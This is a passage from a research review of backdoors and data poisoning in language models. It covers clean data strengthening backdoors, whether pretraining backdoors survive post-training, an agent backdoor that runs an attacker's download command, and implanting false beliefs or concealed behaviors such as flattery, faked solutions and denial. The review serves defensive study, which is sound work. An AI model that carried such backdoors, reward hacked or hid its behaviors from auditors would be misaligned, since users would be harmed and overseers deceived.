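Spreading the poison over more steps does not always help, though. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples with different batch sizes. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, the backdoor never appeared, even though smaller batches meant more steps. It appeared in one of three runs with batches of 128 and in all three with batches of 256, though barely in one of them. The smallest batch size that worked was close to the size at which a batch contained one poisoned example on average. Adding clean data at a fixed batch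 size also weakened the backdoor once that average fell below one, so in both cases the clean examples seem to have diluted the poison.

Yet with 1,500 poisoned examples the backdoor held up even when only one appeared in every two batches, and the gibberish backdoor succeeded with far fewer than that. It is unclear why these experiments differ. The poisoned examples in Clarke and colleagues' test were lists of numbers with only a faint statistical trace of the behavior, which may be harder to pick up among clean examples than a long run of nonsense.

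### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

So far, clean data has at best left the poison's effect intact. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also make the poison work, an effect they call homeopathic learning. Their most safety-relevant example involves inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for a bad behavior during training so that the model associates the behavior with the request and doesn't show it without one.

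The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the scoring of small tasks, under a system prompt that made passing the grading script its only goal. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks before this training, under an ordinary system prompt. Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 7% of general questions under the grading-script prompt, up from 4% before training. When only 194 (20%) were poisoned and the other 776 were clean, the rate was higher, at 16%, and under the ordinary prompt it stayed at about 4 to 5%. These figures are averages of each run's highest rate during training.

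In a stronger case, the poison was 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The prompts for these lists all contained the name Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without that instruction to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts mentioning Michael. Training longer on only the poisoned lists did not produce this effect.

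Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. A poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the portions of the German habit that the trained model attaches to each. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples of the same task, training minimizes

$$n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2 + n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2.$$

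The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where both features are present and the habit has its full strength of 1. The second is the error on clean examples, where the task appears without the habit. The last two are penalties for moving away from the original model. The penalty $c$ is much larger than $a$ because a name is a small part of a prompt, so the weights have to change more before the name has much influence.

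Setting the derivatives to zero gives $n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}}) = (a+n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}}$, and therefore

$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+n_c)}.$$

Take 5,000 poisoned examples and the researchers' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$.

| Clean examples | Attached to the task | Attached to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
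| 5,000 | 19% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

Without clean data, the easiest way for the model to fit the poisoned examples is to associate German with number lists. An ordinary chat contains no number lists, so the behavior doesn't appear there, even if the user is called Michael. Training on clean number lists penalizes that association, and the model learns to associate German with the name instead.

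The formula also suggests why the number might not grow with the data. As clean data grows without limit, $b_{\text{trig}}$ approaches $n_p/(n_p+c)$, which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. That limit is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples, 25% for 500 and 3% for 50. This holds only if the penalty that pulls the model back toward the original stays fixed. If the penalty acted at every training step, $c$ would grow with the amount of training. The limit would then depend on the poison rate, and adding clean data would weaken the implanted behavior.

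Some direct evidence supports this mechanism. Clarke and colleagues compared the models' internal activations with the change that an instruction to speak German produces. In the model trained only on poison, the activations had moved slightly in that direction for every name. In the model trained on the mixture, they had moved about six times as far when the prompt mentioned Michael, and hardly at all otherwise.

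The regression does not fit some other results. It implies that poison alone should never be enough, yet Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model from Google, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The regression also does not include batches, so it can't account for the batch-size results.

Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and a small image classifier, so it is unknown whether any of this happens in pretraining. The clean data also has to resemble the poison. In the inoculation experiment, replacing the clean examples with math word problems gave a misalignment rate of 6%, no higher than with poison alone. The gibberish documents begin with ordinary text, so the rest of a web corpus might provide the necessary contrast, but this is a guess.

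### A theory in which dilution still matters

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derive exactly what an attack requires against a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, a model simple enough to solve. The attacker shifts a fraction $\pi$ of one class by a distance $\alpha$ in some direction, which serves as the trigger, and gives those points the wrong label. They ask how large $\alpha$ must be for the attack to work as $\pi$ shrinks.

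The answer depends on whether the neuron can learn new features. If it can only reweight fixed ones, the trigger strength $\alpha$ must grow in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can learn a feature that detects the trigger, $\alpha$ grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so the same attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Networks trained on standard image datasets also needed weaker triggers when they could learn features.

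Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the findings on language models. It suggests that feature learning makes rare poison more effective, but it doesn't imply that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. In their model, success depends on $\pi\alpha^4$, so for a trigger of fixed strength the attacker must poison a fixed fraction of the data, which is the assumption that Souly and colleagues set out to challenge.

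The two could be reconciled if larger models represented the same trigger more distinctly. To offset a 40-fold fall in the poison rate, the trigger's effective strength would have to rise about 2.5-fold. That isn't absurd, but nobody has measured it. The theory's setup may also make the attack look harder than it is. In the theory, clean points vary randomly in the trigger's direction, so some look slightly triggered, whereas most web pages contain nothing resembling an odd string of characters.

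### A toy model of learning and forgetting

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that each poisoned document adds 1 unit to the strength of an association, that every training step removes a fraction $d$ of the current strength, and that the backdoor works once the strength reaches 200. If $N$ documents are spread evenly over $T$ steps, the strength just after the last one is approximately

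$$\frac{1-e^{-dT}}{1-e^{-dT/N}}.$$

Setting this equal to 200 and solving for $N$ gives the required count. With $d$ at one millionth:

| Training steps | Poisoned documents needed | Share of steps with poison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 201 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 210 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 316 | 0.03% |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 0.02% |

While $dT$ is well below 1, the model forgets almost nothing before training ends, so the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow with the length of training. Once $dT$ is well above 1, only documents from roughly the last million steps still contribute much at the end, so the attacker needs a constant rate of poisoned documents throughout training.

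Faster learning in larger models can extend the flat part. If the model trained for a million steps gained 1.6 units from each document instead of 1, it would again need only about 200. Clean data that contradicts the trigger would increase $d$ and end the flat part sooner.

In these terms, the results of Souly and colleagues would belong near the top of the table, or in a range where faster learning offsets forgetting. But we can infer little from a range where the required count stays flat about where it will start to grow. The count rises by nine documents between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and more than sixfold between 1 million and 10 million.

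Research on memorization gives some reason to expect that the number will eventually grow with the data. *Hubble* (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and inserted passages such as biographies and book excerpts. How well a model memorized a passage depended on how often the passage appeared relative to the size of the corpus, and models could forget passages that did not recur. The paper recommends larger corpora as a way to dilute sensitive text.

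This doesn't refute a constant count for backdoors. To recite a passage, a model must store a long, specific sequence, whereas a backdoor is a short association repeated across hundreds of poisoned documents. *Hubble*'s 1B model also trained on 500 billion tokens, or 500 per parameter. That is over twelve times the highest ratio that Souly and colleagues tested, so the model had more opportunity to forget.

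## Does a behavior planted in pretraining survive the training that follows?

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to poison base models, which few people use directly. An attacker who poisons pretraining data needs the planted behavior to survive supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all of which the developer does with data the attacker has probably never seen. In experiments, some backdoors have survived almost intact and others have nearly disappeared. The difference seems to depend partly on whether the later training happens to work against the planted behavior.

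### The first tests

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison models during pretraining and then check what remained after post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and turned each into a chatbot with clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The poison consisted of conversations that demonstrated the behavior. Every chatbot uses a chat format, a set of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. An outsider wouldn't know which format the developer uses, so the team wrote the conversations in the formats of five other chatbots.

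The researchers tried four attacks, each in separate models. In three, a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (which might be confidential) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favor one side in comparisons, such as whether HP or Epson printers are more reliable.

The gibberish backdoor survived almost completely, and models responded to up to 100% of triggered prompts with nonsense. The prompt-repeating backdoor survived too. In models with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten extraction attack did in unpoisoned models. The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive. Its trigger often made the models incoherent, but a safety classifier detected no consistent increase in harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer harmful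 requests coherently, so safety training may not be the only reason this backdoor failed.

Of the four attacks, the comparison attack most resembles a loyalty to Brindle & Rowe. It covered 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, and in the poisoned conversations the assistant always took the same side of each pair. After post-training, the models still leaned toward that side when the questions were reworded. However, the test only compared the probabilities of two prewritten answers, and only for pairs that the poison had covered. A model could show this preference without ever favoring a company in a summary or a purchasing decision.

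The team tried smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish backdoor. It clearly survived at a rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but not at the next lower rate, about 100,000 tokens. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contain 420,000 tokens, which is between those amounts, so it is still unknown whether a gibberish backdoor planted with that much poison would survive post-training.

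Earlier in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about safety training in *Sleeper Agents*. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor. Both persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. The experiment is therefore evidence that safety training can leave a well-established backdoor in place, but it did not test whether a few web pages could establish one.

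Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated part of the work by Zhang and colleagues. To save money, they ran ten unrelated experiments while pretraining a single model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. In one experiment, they planted two backdoors, the gibberish one at a rate of 0.01% and the prompt-repeating one at 0.1%. Both worked, even though the model trained on about 140 tokens per parameter, far more than the Chinchilla rule suggests. The prompt-repeating backdoor also worked in a model with only 179 million parameters. But they tested their models straight after pretraining, without any safety tuning, so the claim that the backdoors persist still needs to be replicated.

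### Fading under clean training

More pretraining on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on poisoned data until the German backdoor worked almost every time, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate declined gradually. In another run, with five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each equal drop took several times as much clean training as the one before.

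A backdoor that fades logarithmically could survive training on a lot of clean text. But the experiment covers only a short stretch of training. At Pythia's batch size, 1,700 steps are about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1% of the model's full pretraining. The speed of the decline also depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they couldn't find a rule for this in their three runs. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

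Bordt and Pawelczyk measured forgetting of ordinary text in their ten-experiment run. After the model trained on a batch once, its error on that batch fell for about 25 steps, then drifted back up to the level of a model that had never seen the batch. Benchmark questions that appeared with their answers four times in the training data raised the final model's score on them by about one percentage point, while those that appeared 144 times raised it by 19 points. Poisoned documents scattered through a corpus are more like the repeated questions than the single batch, since they keep renewing the same association until the poisoning stops.

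Post-training can remove a backdoor much faster if it targets the planted behavior. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training by fine-tuning their poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples nearly eliminated the German backdoor, whether or not ordinary instruction training came first. In GPT-3.5-turbo, where the backdoor came from fine-tuning, about 100 examples cut its success rate to below 30%.

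These examples taught the models not to write German, which was what the trigger made them do. Safety training similarly teaches models to refuse the harmful requests that a backdoor would make them answer, which may be why that backdoor was the one that didn't survive in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Ordinary post-training, like most clean data, contains little that contradicts a gibberish backdoor. These results suggest that a backdoor is less likely to survive training that contradicts it, but the *Sleeper Agents* result doesn't fit this pattern neatly.

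Two studies of backdoors planted after pretraining also disagree on whether later training removes them. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded more than 90% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, but clean preference training deactivated it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean supervised fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate in agents from 100% to between 7 and 20%, and that reinforcement learning did not consistently reduce it further.

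### A backdoor that reaches a finished agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues extended this work from chatbots to agents. Their agent operates a command line, so its output runs as commands on the user's computer. They planted a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so a model that has learned only one command can still do many kinds of damage.

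The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained the models without any poison, using about 144,000 supervised examples (many of them command-line tasks), about 9,400 preference pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

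One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a type of file path associated with one organization, ordinary text that could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. For each trigger, the team made two kinds of poison. The declarative documents stated in technical prose that the command goes with the trigger. The demonstrations were transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The team trained poisoned models with three random seeds for each combination of model size, trigger and kind of poison, for a total of 36 models.

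The researchers then gave each finished agent about 1,000 new requests containing its trigger and let it attempt each one 32 times. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt included the command. The table shows the share of requests counted as successes and the share of individual attempts that included the command.

| Trigger | Model | Declarative documents, any of 32 attempts | Declarative documents, single attempt | Demonstrations, any of 32 attempts | Demonstrations, single attempt |
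|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary text | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are averages over three seeds, and individual runs varied a lot. For the 1.7B model with declarative documents and the ordinary-text trigger, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

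A behavior planted in pretraining can become stronger after later training. In the 4B model with declarative documents and the ordinary-text trigger, the 32-attempt figure averaged 30.2% after pretraining, rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and barely changed during preference training and reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the agent's chat format. The clean fine-tuning taught it that format, which allowed it to express what it had learned from the poison. A developer who tested only the base model could have badly underestimated the problem.

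Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the larger models' higher success rates come from size alone. This result agrees with the evidence that larger models learn more from each example, and also shows that what they learn can last through post-training.

The team also trained models without poison, and these never produced the command. The poisoned models produced it on a few requests without a trigger, but in no more than 0.06% of attempts. In standard tests of capability after pretraining, the poisoned models scored within a point of the unpoisoned ones.

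The controls are weaker for the ordinary-text trigger than for the rare string. For the rare string, the researchers tested the same requests again without the trigger. The requests with the ordinary-text trigger asked for help setting up software, and the paper describes no matching set with unrelated file paths. The model may therefore have partly learned to produce the command when someone asks for setup help. The two triggers are also hard to compare, because downloading and running a program is a natural response to a setup request, and the researchers deliberately excluded such requests from the rare-string test. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% could come from the requests rather than the triggers.

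### One success in 32 attempts

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt figure, 92.7%, by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attack that takes over a computer. But the chance that the agent runs the command when it sees the trigger was 50.9%, and people could easily mistake the 92.7% for that chance.

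The relation between the two figures also depends on how the successes are distributed. If every attempt at every request had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the expected share of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

For the 4B model with declarative documents and the rare string, $p$ was 1.8%. If every request had the same chance of success, the agent would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 44% of requests. It did so on only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of requests. It produced the command in roughly one in six tries on those requests and never on the others. The wording or the task evidently mattered as well as the trigger.

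Demonstrations with the ordinary-text trigger succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts. If these successes are occasional and isolated, that rate gives about a 3% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, close to the observed 3.2%. Counting any success in 32 attempts therefore makes demonstrations look stronger relative to declarative documents. Declarative documents did about 30 times as well by that measure and about 500 times as well on single attempts, though rounding makes the second ratio very rough.

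The right measure depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs only one break-in cares about the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Someone who wanted an assistant to recommend Brindle & Rowe to most customers would care about the success rate of a single attempt, since a bias that appears in one conversation out of a thousand would add few tea sales.

### How much poison it took

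The strong results come from a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which must be about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues don't give that number, but they say that 0.01% was 50,000 documents. They also trained some models with less poison, always in the form of declarative documents and always with a single seed.

| Model | Training tokens | Trigger | Documents | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
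| 4B | 100 billion | Rare string | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4B | 100 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4B | 100 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.6B and 1.7B | 15 and 40 billion | Ordinary text | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.00% |
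| 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B (five runs) | 15 to 100 billion | Either | 250 | 0.0% | 0.00% |

According to the abstract, the attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. In that run, 14 of the 1,000 requests (1.4%) produced the command at least once, in about 22 of 32,000 attempts. The effect is real, since the same tasks never produced the command without the trigger, but it is tiny. The difference between 1.4% with 2,500 documents and 0.8% with 50,000 is presumably noise, as Hu and colleagues say. The run with about 500,000 documents was the most successful of the three seeds at that poisoning rate, so the drop to 50,000 looks steeper than it would from the average of 10.5%.

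Five failures with 250 documents are consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding of a near-constant count, because that count can still differ from one behavior to another. It could be 250 for gibberish and 100,000 for a working command in a finished agent.

Hu and colleagues' documents were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens by the rates they report, against 1,680 for the gibberish documents. Their 250 documents therefore contain about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Their run with 2,500 documents comes closest to that total. Even in that comparison, Souly and colleagues tested base models for a behavior that needs no chat format, while Hu and colleagues tested agents after three further stages of training. When an attack with little poison fails in such an agent, we can't tell from these results whether the model never learned the association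 or the later training removed it.

The results also don't confirm a constant count. A proper test would hold the number of poisoned documents fixed and vary the amount of clean data. In the three 4B runs the corpus stayed the same, so the count and the poisoning rate fell together. The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents come closer to the right design, since the corpus grew from 15 to 40 to 100 billion tokens along with the model, but the attack's success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. The middle figure makes it unsafe to conclude from the other two that a sevenfold fall in the poisoning rate did not weaken the attack. It is higher than the result for any of the three 1.7B models trained with about ten times as many poisoned documents in the larger corpus, which ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. Either the smaller corpus or chance helped the attack a great deal.

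The largest gap in the evidence is for the most alarming case, the ordinary-text trigger. When Hu and colleagues tested it on the 4B model, the attack reached 92.7% with about 500,000 documents and zero with 250. It could start working at almost any count in between.

### Did the documents teach a belief?

Hu and colleagues offer one possible explanation for the advantage of declarative documents. They suggest that demonstrations teach a response pattern, while declarative documents teach a belief about what the situation calls for. Clean post-training can easily overwrite the pattern because it shows the model responding differently in similar situations. It doesn't correct the belief, so the agent keeps acting on it, even in a chat format that was absent from the poisoned data. The idea comes from research on synthetic document fine-tuning.

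The measurements don't show that post-training overwrote a behavior learned from the demonstrations. In the 4B model with the ordinary-text trigger, demonstrations scored 0.0% after pretraining, 3.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after preference training and 3.2% after reinforcement learning. If overwriting were the main problem, they should have worked after pretraining and stopped working later. Overwriting is still possible, because the base model couldn't yet use the agent's chat format, so the test may have missed a response pattern the model had already learned. Supervised fine-tuning could then have taught the format and overwritten the pattern at the same time, though nobody has observed this.

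The chat format is a serious rival explanation. The demonstrations used 32 formats and deliberately excluded the one the finished agent uses, since an outsider realistically wouldn't know it. The model may have learned to respond to the trigger with the command in those 32 formats without generalizing to a new one. The declarative documents had no chat format, so what the model learned from them could not be tied to one. Testing the demonstration models in one of the 32 formats would help check this explanation. If they produced the command, the problem would be transfer between formats. This matters for insider attacks because an insider would know the agent's format and could use it in the demonstrations.

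Format can't be the full explanation, however. Zhang and colleagues also used demonstrations in formats other than the deployed one, and three of their four attacks survived post-training. Writing gibberish or copying a prompt may carry over between formats more easily than producing an exact command. Zhang and colleagues included ordinary chats in post-training, while Hu and colleagues included tens of thousands of command-line tasks, whose correct answers compete directly with a wrong command. In the newer experiment, the declarative documents also came in a wider range of styles than the demonstrations, which may have helped the model apply what it had learned to unfamiliar requests.

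"Belief" may also be too strong a word. These documents state a rule, but they also quote the command, usually close to the trigger. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of such texts will learn that the command tends to follow the trigger, and this association might be enough to make the model produce the command later in a conversation. Asking the models what an agent ought to do when it sees the trigger, and why, would help show whether they believe the rule or have only learned the association.

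The ordinary-text trigger generalized beyond the file paths in the poison. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4B model's 32-attempt success rate was 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for paths in the poison. The experiment could not test whether the behavior also generalized, because the command was always the same. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open whether a behavior that has to adapt to each situation could last as well as a memorized string.

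## What do documents and demonstrations each teach a model in fine-tuning?

It is easier to test whether declarative documents teach a belief by using them in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because experiments cost less and the results are easier to examine closely. Researchers usually take a finished assistant, train it on documents or conversations, and test how its answers and actions have changed.

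These experiments give the idea some support, since models trained on documents apply the content in tasks that look nothing like the documents. But a model can endorse an implanted claim in many tests and still respond to later training in a way one would not expect from the claim.

### Two training signals

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues described synthetic document fine-tuning in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They start with a description of a world where some claim is true. A language model turns the description into thousands of texts set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the target model trains on these as if they were more pretraining data.

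Training on an article about Orrin makes the sentence "Orrin suggests Brindle & Rowe" more probable. When a model trains on a conversation, the loss usually covers only the response, so the model becomes more likely to make that recommendation when it responds as Orrin.

A demonstration thus trains a model to produce the behavior, while a document trains it to produce text about the behavior. To act on the article, the model has to make connections that the article leaves out. It has to treat itself as Orrin, recognize a customer's question as the kind of occasion described, and turn a statement about Orrin into a response of its own. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an example in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack (get a high score by exploiting a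 flaw in how a task is scored), without showing it, could make a model do it more or less often. They presented the work as preliminary.

Demonstrations have a different limitation, because they don't state the rule. Twenty conversations in which Orrin recommends a Brindle & Rowe breakfast blend would fit a preference for the company and a preference for breakfast tea equally well. How far the behavior spreads depends on what the model infers from the examples. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions less similar in meaning to those conversations, but their behavior also changed on a separate test of gender bias.

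### How deep an implanted belief goes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built on Wang and colleagues' method to test whether models believe implanted claims or merely repeat them. They call a belief deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

Researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, training a separate copy of the model for each one. Each copy trained on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The claims fell into four groups.

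| Kind of claim | Example | Conflict with what the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts some training data |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts world knowledge on closer inspection |
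| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

For comparison, the team also tried to convey the same claims through persuasive system prompts and through a technique that edits selected weights.

The researchers tested whether a model used a claim by giving it tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of 350°F, had to program a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents used the false temperature in these tasks. The other claims had similar effects, though the egregious ones were less reliable. Prompted models did about as well, but models with edited weights mostly did not.

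This is good evidence that documents can affect what a model does as well as what it says. But a model that sets an oven to 450°F has learned a wrong fact, and its aim is still to bake the user's cake. Loyalty to Brindle & Rowe would require it to serve someone else's aims at the user's expense. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only isolated facts, not beliefs about values.

The methods differed when the researchers challenged the implanted claims. They told models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some defended it by citing details from the invented world. Letting Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reason for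 up to 1,200 tokens also had a negligible effect on six implanted claims.

The egregious claims were more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This may only mean that different requests draw on different things the model has learned, though the same behavior in a person would suggest confusion or insincerity.

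The internal tests also gave mixed results. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Probes trained on ordinary facts classified most implanted falsehoods as true, but they did the same with prompted models, which abandoned the claims under pressure, so passing this test can't show much about how deeply a model holds a claim. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained probes to find a difference that would also hold for claims left out of the probes' training. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all the events dated after the training data ends and three of the five dated before. The probes may have detected quirks of the synthetic text instead of disbelief, since that text contained more words expressing surprise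 than ordinary web pages.

The best predictor of success was the false claim's plausibility to the model before fine-tuning, measured by the probability the model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. Plausibility explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Similarly, backdoors last longer when clean data doesn't contradict them. By this standard, a claim that Orrin prefers one tea company should be easy to implant, because the model's earlier training data contained nothing about Orrin.

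### Documents in the form of a chat

Documents and demonstrations usually differ in both format and content. Slocum and colleagues partly separated format from content by writing synthetic conversations in which an assistant states the false claim. In one, a user developing a course for apprentice bakers asks for reading on oven temperatures, and the assistant insists on 450°F. The conversations worked less well than documents when the model trained only on the assistant's responses, but equally well when it also trained on the user's messages.

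The document format is therefore not essential. The conversations and documents both stated the claim explicitly. The researchers did not test conversations in which the assistant acts on the claim without stating it, so the experiment does not show how a demonstration alone compares with a document.

Changing which tokens the model trained on was enough to make the baking conversations less effective. So although demonstrations did much worse than declarative documents for the agent backdoor, that gap need not reflect a general difference between the two formats.

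### The same behavior taught both ways

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *AuditBench*. They taught the same 14 hidden behaviors once with documents and once with demonstrations. The behaviors included flattery, faking solutions to impossible programming problems, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They again used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the base model, and trained it to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

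For the demonstrations, they fine-tuned a model on 3,000 conversations designed to bring out the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. The first set included some borderline situations in which PRISM-4 should behave normally. For the documents, they generated 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behavior in PRISM-4. They then trained every model to stop admitting to its behavior, using either supervised fine-tuning or a form of preference training that also penalizes confessions. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of teaching them, and two ways of teaching concealment produced 56 models.

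Documents and demonstrations both produced the intended behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of the 56 models through 50 scenarios and had another model score how clearly it showed its behavior. All 56 showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama. The researchers chart the strength of each behavior but don't use it to rank the two forms. A ranking would be hard to interpret because the concealment training, which came before this test, included 1,000 demonstrations of the behavior for every model, so the document models had learned from both forms. The researchers report, however, that 40,000 documents were already enough to produce the behavior before the concealment training.

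The models also needed a cue to connect the PRISM-4 documents they were trained on with themselves. During testing, a system prompt identified them as PRISM-4 without describing the behavior.

The two forms differed more clearly in how easily an auditor could discover the behavior. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what the researchers had planted. Averaged over all the sets of tools it tried, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document models with the weaker concealment training and 22.2% of runs on demonstration models with the stronger kind. These models differed in both form and concealment training, so the next table compares the two forms with the same concealment training.

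| Auditor's tools | Concealment training | Success on document models | Success on demonstration models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Weaker | 40.2% | About 34% |
| Tools that read or alter the model's activations (average of five) | Weaker | 46.9% | About 34% |
| Continuing many short texts outside the chat format | Average of both | 84.6% | About 31% |

The 31% is calculated from the published averages, assuming the four groups of models count equally. With conversation alone, the gap between the forms is only about six points. It is very large with the text-continuation tool, which lets a model continue raw text instead of answering a question. Continuing text closely resembles how the document models were trained, so they tend to produce the kind of text they trained on.

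Before the concealment training, the document models also confessed often, while most of the demonstration models didn't do so reliably. Training on descriptions of its behavior gives a model words for that behavior, while a model trained on demonstrations may behave the same way without being able to describe it well.

This difference may also come from how the researchers made the data. They generated the demonstrations with an assistant instructed never to admit to the behavior, so the models trained on them had examples of not admitting it. The instructions for creating the documents also said that PRISM-4 denies having the behavior. If the documents included that detail, as they presumably did, the models trained on them learned the behavior but did not learn to deny it.

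Demonstrations can leave traces too. One model trained on demonstrations gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditor made it write messages as the user, it wrote some in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor identified the behavior in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 15 of 16 for the model trained on documents to do the same thing.

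### A belief that did not guide later learning

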